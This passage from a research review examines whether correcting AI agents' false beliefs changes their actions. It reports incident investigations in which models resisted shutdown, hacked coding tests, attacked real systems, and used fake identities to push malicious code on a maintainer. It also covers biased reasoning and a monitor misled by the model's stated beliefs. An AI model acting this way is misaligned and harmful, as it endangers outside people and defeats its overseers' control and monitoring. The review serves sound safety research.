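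Other evidence suggests that information in a model does not always affect its actions. In the maze experiments, Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with text from another decision, and its move followed the new text. When they edited its internal activity, they had only limited control over the move, even though the activity clearly contained information about the maze. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) cites research on a different kind of decision, in which the model's knowledge settled tens of layers before the part of the network that controlled the action.

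OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a related failure. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores were about the same on tests of how they acted as agents. This is another case in which a model's answers changed more than its actions, though it is only indirect evidence about correcting beliefs, because the documents described behaviour instead of stating a fact about the world.

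An editor can also change the behaviour directly instead of the belief. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) applies editing methods to agents' ethical choices, and reports that the edits could make agents either more benevolent or more harmful, in particular situations or in general. This approach doesn't require identifying the false belief, so it could work even when an agent's stated reason is useless, but it leaves any false belief in place.

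### Overriding an existing belief

Even a belief that passes the usual tests may not shape what the model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied models that learn to cheat on coding tests, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. Such models can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier researchers had found that they could prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. This probably works because the model then does not learn to associate its behaviour with being bad.

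Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect by changing the model's beliefs beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than before.

But when the model that had read the documents later learned to cheat, it misbehaved more in other situations than models that had learned to cheat without reading them. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The instruction used by earlier researchers did prevent the problem in the same experiment.

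Document training did work when the model had no existing association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences. After it learned to cheat, this copy judged ethical questions by consequences much more often. They suggest that document training can add a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, at least with the amount of training they used. They tested only one model and one set of coding tasks.

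This is discouraging for belief correction, which usually has to override something the model has already learned. But the link between cheating and bad behaviour probably draws on a huge range of training data. The belief that a certain backup program copies photographs is much narrower, so it may be easier to replace.

### Side effects

Training on documents can damage a model in ways unrelated to the new fact. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on documents about a single false fact made models much worse at saying whether things were real or fictional. Their method, which trained on thousands of facts, preserved most of this ability. Højmark and Scheurer found that one large model ended 2 to 10 per cent of its responses with gibberish after document training, and a quick check of two standard tests showed lower scores.

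Some of these effects may come from training on false claims or on text that does not look like a conversation, so a true correction could do less harm. But even a true correction involves a trade-off between getting the model to use the new fact when it is relevant and keeping it from mentioning the fact when it isn't. Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and put a special tag before each invented document, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations. Højmark and Scheurer removed the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, because these precautions also made the model less likely to use the fact when it was relevant. For example, an agent trained hard enough to remember the gap in a backup program while it clears a disk may also mention that gap to a user who wants help choosing a camera.

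## Investigations of harmful actions by AI agents

After a real incident, researchers have to infer why an agent acted from a record of what it did and wrote, whereas in belief editing they choose a belief and observe how it affects the model's behavior. The agent's stated reason is only a hypothesis about the cause. Several investigations have tested such hypotheses by changing the agent's information or instructions and resampling its actions.

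### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade Research had reported that some models interfere with a shutdown that would stop them from finishing a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in 2025, looks for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model has to solve a series of maths problems and then submit all its answers. The third problem comes with a message that the model's next request will shut down the machine, so obeying means giving up the task.

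The model made that request at once in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when nobody had mentioned a shutdown beforehand, compared with 84 per cent when the user had warned it that such a message might come and that it must comply. In the remaining runs it did things such as read the shutdown script or try to disable it. Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request as a failure to comply, even looking through the files.

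Whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress, though its behavior could pass for self-preservation. The researchers suspected that it did not know which instruction took priority, so they rewrote the user's message to rank the shutdown above everything else. The model then complied in all 1,000 runs.

They also tested self-preservation more directly. When they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, it still complied every time. It also complied every time with the earlier, unclear instructions if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in 500 runs of each version.

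But the rewritten message may have worked for other reasons. It also told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some runs the model had stopped issuing commands, thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. In 89 per cent of the failures that followed a warning, the model had wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A clear order to allow the shutdown would also resolve that doubt.

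### Whether a clearer instruction reveals the cause

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model that wanted to avoid shutdown, but cared more about explicit orders, would also have complied with the new message. In the commenter's view, the model had worked out that staying on would help it reach its goal, as it would for almost any goal, and the instruction outweighed this reasoning without removing it. If so, developers would need a separate instruction for every harmful act that is useful to the model's goal, such as reporting a user to the government.

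One of the authors replied that a model might resist shutdown just to finish its current task, or because training had given it a general tendency to preserve itself. Finishing the task and following instructions are enough to explain all the results. The author accepted that a general tendency might also exist but no longer saw this experiment as evidence for it. The commenter answered that resisting shutdown to finish a task was already the worrying part, because a model that thought harder would find that the same reasoning applied to many other tasks.

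Both accept that the model resisted in order to finish its task. They disagree about what it would do in other situations, which the experiment did not test. It is also debatable whether the model had a false belief. The original instructions conflicted, so the new message resolved that conflict more than it corrected a mistake.

Unclear priorities do not explain every case of resistance to shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording of the instruction affected how often models obeyed, and they obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the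 user's message.

Google DeepMind tested clarified instructions from Palisade's follow-up work in its set-up and found them less effective than its own instructions. This supports its view that small changes in wording have large effects. The 100 per cent compliance is therefore a result for one wording in one environment.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Each model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of data. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed the real targets were part of the simulation.

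Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had reread the models' reasoning, questioned them at many points in the record, and rerun them with altered evidence.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly during the incident that it was in a simulation.

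That belief was false, but it was reasonable at first because the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic therefore needed to find out why the model kept the belief and whether it would have behaved differently without it.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the command outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs probably came from a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly identified new evidence as real in only three cases, or 1 per cent of its actions. It described 72 per cent of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

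The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question that the original model could ignore. Unlike the copies, the original model had also read that there was no internet access, which gave it a fair reason to doubt an ambiguous sign.

Neither difference explains how the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of answers. Within 200 actions, the figure fell to about 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Signs that the model was on the real internet kept accumulating over the same period.

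It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not see, doing so in 27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was continuing given that chance, the model called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most, although it had learned nothing new. Across all such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

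### Hints and plain statements

The researchers then changed the evidence just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs of a real system, such as production certificate details, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs whether the researchers added evidence of a real system, evidence of a simulation, or nothing. In one run it noted that the repository looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and wrote "proceeding regardless".

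The belief may still have influenced the attack. An agent can mention that a target might be real without being sure of it, and one that cares little about harm may continue until it is almost certain. The folder agent's calculation applies here too, with finishing the exercise worth 1 to the model and harming a real system worth −L. If the model sees a 5 per cent chance that the system is real, it continues if L is below 20. If the new evidence raises that chance to 50 per cent, it still continues if L is below 2. It would stop for every L above 1 only if it were nearly certain that the system was real.

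In another of Anthropic's tests, the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never went ahead with publishing the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The belief in a simulation therefore made some difference, but even a weak belief was enough for the model to carry on. Anthropic calls this willingness to act on a weak belief recklessness, and it is a second fault that correcting the model's belief about the target would not remove.

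The timing of a correction mattered as well. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. An investigator who checked only the model's next action would have greatly overestimated how well the reminder worked.

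### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden data on the exercise machine, searched more widely, and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway, downloading users' records and altering some of them. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

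Anthropic tested this reason by inserting different pieces of information:

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to get past access controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a business registered years ago | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A firm note from the user that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

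More evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior, as expected from its own account, but evidence that the model lacked permission changed it a lot. In this case, investigators used the model's stated reason to find a false belief that affected its action, namely that it had permission.

However, the notice and the note were also prohibitions. The model may have obeyed them without changing its belief about what the organisers had arranged, so the objection to the shutdown experiment applies here too. The belief was also not very firm. When the researchers asked the model to divide its confidence among three possibilities, it gave an average of 25 per cent to the company having nothing to do with the exercise. In 75 per cent of answers it said that it had authorisation, but when they asked who had granted this and whether it covered a real company's live system,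 it conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

In reruns of key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5 per cent of the time. It apparently had what it needed to reject the assumption but rarely examined it. Telling it about this one company would not change that habit.

### The research model that stopped

The third incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target disappeared when the exercise machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. It then broke into a nearby system that belonged to an outside organisation. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

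This looks like an agent that corrected its own false belief and then behaved well. But when Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, it rarely stopped within the next ten actions:

| Change | Runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and details replaced with fictional ones | 0% |
| Neutral statement placed in its reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the setting was simulated | 0% |
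| Statement that the setting was real | 100% |

Interrupting the model's reasoning with a neutral statement had only a small effect, so most of the rise to 100 per cent must have come from the content of the direct statement about the setting. By contrast, hand-written sentences had little effect in the blackmail study.

The belief that the setting was simulated therefore does much better on the causal test here than it did for Mythos 5. The experiment doesn't show how to get a model to accept the truth without writing it into its reasoning. The company's real name was good evidence, but it stopped the model in only about one run in 18.

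Correcting the belief did not stop the model from looking for a target either. Anthropic reran the earlier period of testing, giving the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model accepted this and did not attack the real systems in any run, but in every run it began looking for another target that might be simulated. It still had the same goal and no way to reach it, so it could easily have mistaken the next real system for a simulated one.

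The researchers had more success when they told the model that it could end an impossible exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target. This prevented the harm without changing the model's beliefs about the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after accidentally making its own target unreachable. That model had tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work.

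### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Also in July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

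Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them. In August, AISI could not say how far the model believed this. In some runs, the task was misconfigured and seemed to have no legitimate solution, but the model also went beyond its task in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues returned to the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They either let the model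 continue from each version with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

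If the researchers had only questioned the model, they would have thought they had corrected it. Five of the six other models tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where the models answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

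The correction also weakened as the attack went on. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not explain this change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those runs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

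Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's investigation, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's own incidents independently, and AISI is sharing its records with METR for a separate review. These reviews matter because the detailed accounts so far come from the model's developer and the institute whose test went wrong.

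### Biased reasoning

Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning". It differs from an ordinary mistake, in which a belief leads to an action, because the agent holds the belief partly because it permits an action the agent is already inclined to take.

Suppose the folder agent is set on freeing space. It decides from an old backup log that the photographs are safe. When the user tells it that the backup failed, it decides that the photographs are duplicates. When the user says they aren't, it decides that nobody has opened them for years. Each stated belief may be false and may seem to matter, but correcting it only makes the agent look for another reason to delete the photographs. This differs from having two sufficient reasons from the start, because the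 investigator can't list the later reasons until the agent has produced them.

Some of Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated follow this pattern closely. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. In 17 per cent, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. That argument works only if the exercise had authorised the attack. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as signs of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

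A model that merely reasoned badly should sometimes also give invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, but the researchers saw no clear cases of this. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation.

A more innocent possibility is that the model had learned to expect simulations. Many of its training tasks used simulated websites and applications, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This would be more like a pupil's misconception, and better evidence might correct it. But it does not easily explain why Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the risk when challenged, or why its answers changed when it thought its operators would not read them. The change in its answers was fairly small, though, and both causes could have contributed.

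The research model admitted the problem much more readily. When the researchers objected that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of a real system, it accepted at least part of the criticism every time. In 28 per cent of its answers, it also concluded that the setting was real. Asking whether the reasoning was fair may therefore work better for some models than disputing the belief itself.

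### Readings of internal states

Since Mythos 5's statements were unreliable, Anthropic also looked for signs of what the model represented internally. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. When the model wrote that its environment was simulated, activity linked to words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in the text, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences.

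A second tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary English. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's paragraph indicated that the environment was real, although the model expressed no doubt in the surrounding text. At one point the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the tool's output described a real one.

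These results fit the idea that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but they are weak evidence for it. The autoencoder can produce false details. A model may also represent that a page looks like a real payment service without concluding that it is one.

Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to answers in which the model described its actions as harmless. For 4 per cent of 2,430 answers, the autoencoder's output repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for instance by building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the autoencoder may only have described that text. Anthropic considers these outputs inconclusive on their own and relies more on the model's reasoning and its answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

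The research model's reasoning gave little sign of hidden doubts about the setting. But at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real, the autoencoder's output consistently described the model as constructing reasons to carry on.

### A stated belief that misled a monitor

Anthropic uses a monitoring program based on a language model to review records of its agents' actions. When Anthropic tested part of this program on the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It classed the activity as allowed because the model claimed in its reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the program flagged about 50 per cent. Both the program and Anthropic's July report had wrongly treated the model's stated belief as an adequate explanation of its actions.

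Removing the reasoning from every record would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the research model's attack only when the model's reasoning described the harm. The commands and their results alone did not trigger a warning, perhaps because they did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would apparently have caught both attacks.

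### Changing how a model reaches convenient beliefs

Because biased reasoning can produce new false beliefs, Anthropic has tried to reduce the bias itself. One method is to take an ordinary training task, make it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early tasks of this kind. Employees found the version trained without these tasks more usable. Anthropic released that version, partly because it worried that the tasks made the model lazy, but now considers the decision a mistake.

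In a later experiment, the researchers took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it on a wider range of alignment tasks. They scored its biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 at the starting point. This is some evidence that training can make a model less likely to adopt a convenient belief, whatever the belief is about. The researchers did not find a single root cause of the problem.

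Newer models also behave better, but it is hard to tell why. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. But the newer Anthropic models also considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of possible testing explains the improvement.

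The simulated exercises have another weakness as evidence about false beliefs. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. An investigator could not have prevented those attacks by correcting that belief, because it was true. The attacks were still outside the task the model had been given.

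When the newer Anthropic models explained why they held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons in its chain of thought were mainly practical obstacles. If those reasons are faithful, it might attack once the obstacles are gone, and its clean record in these exercises is weak evidence of what it would do then.
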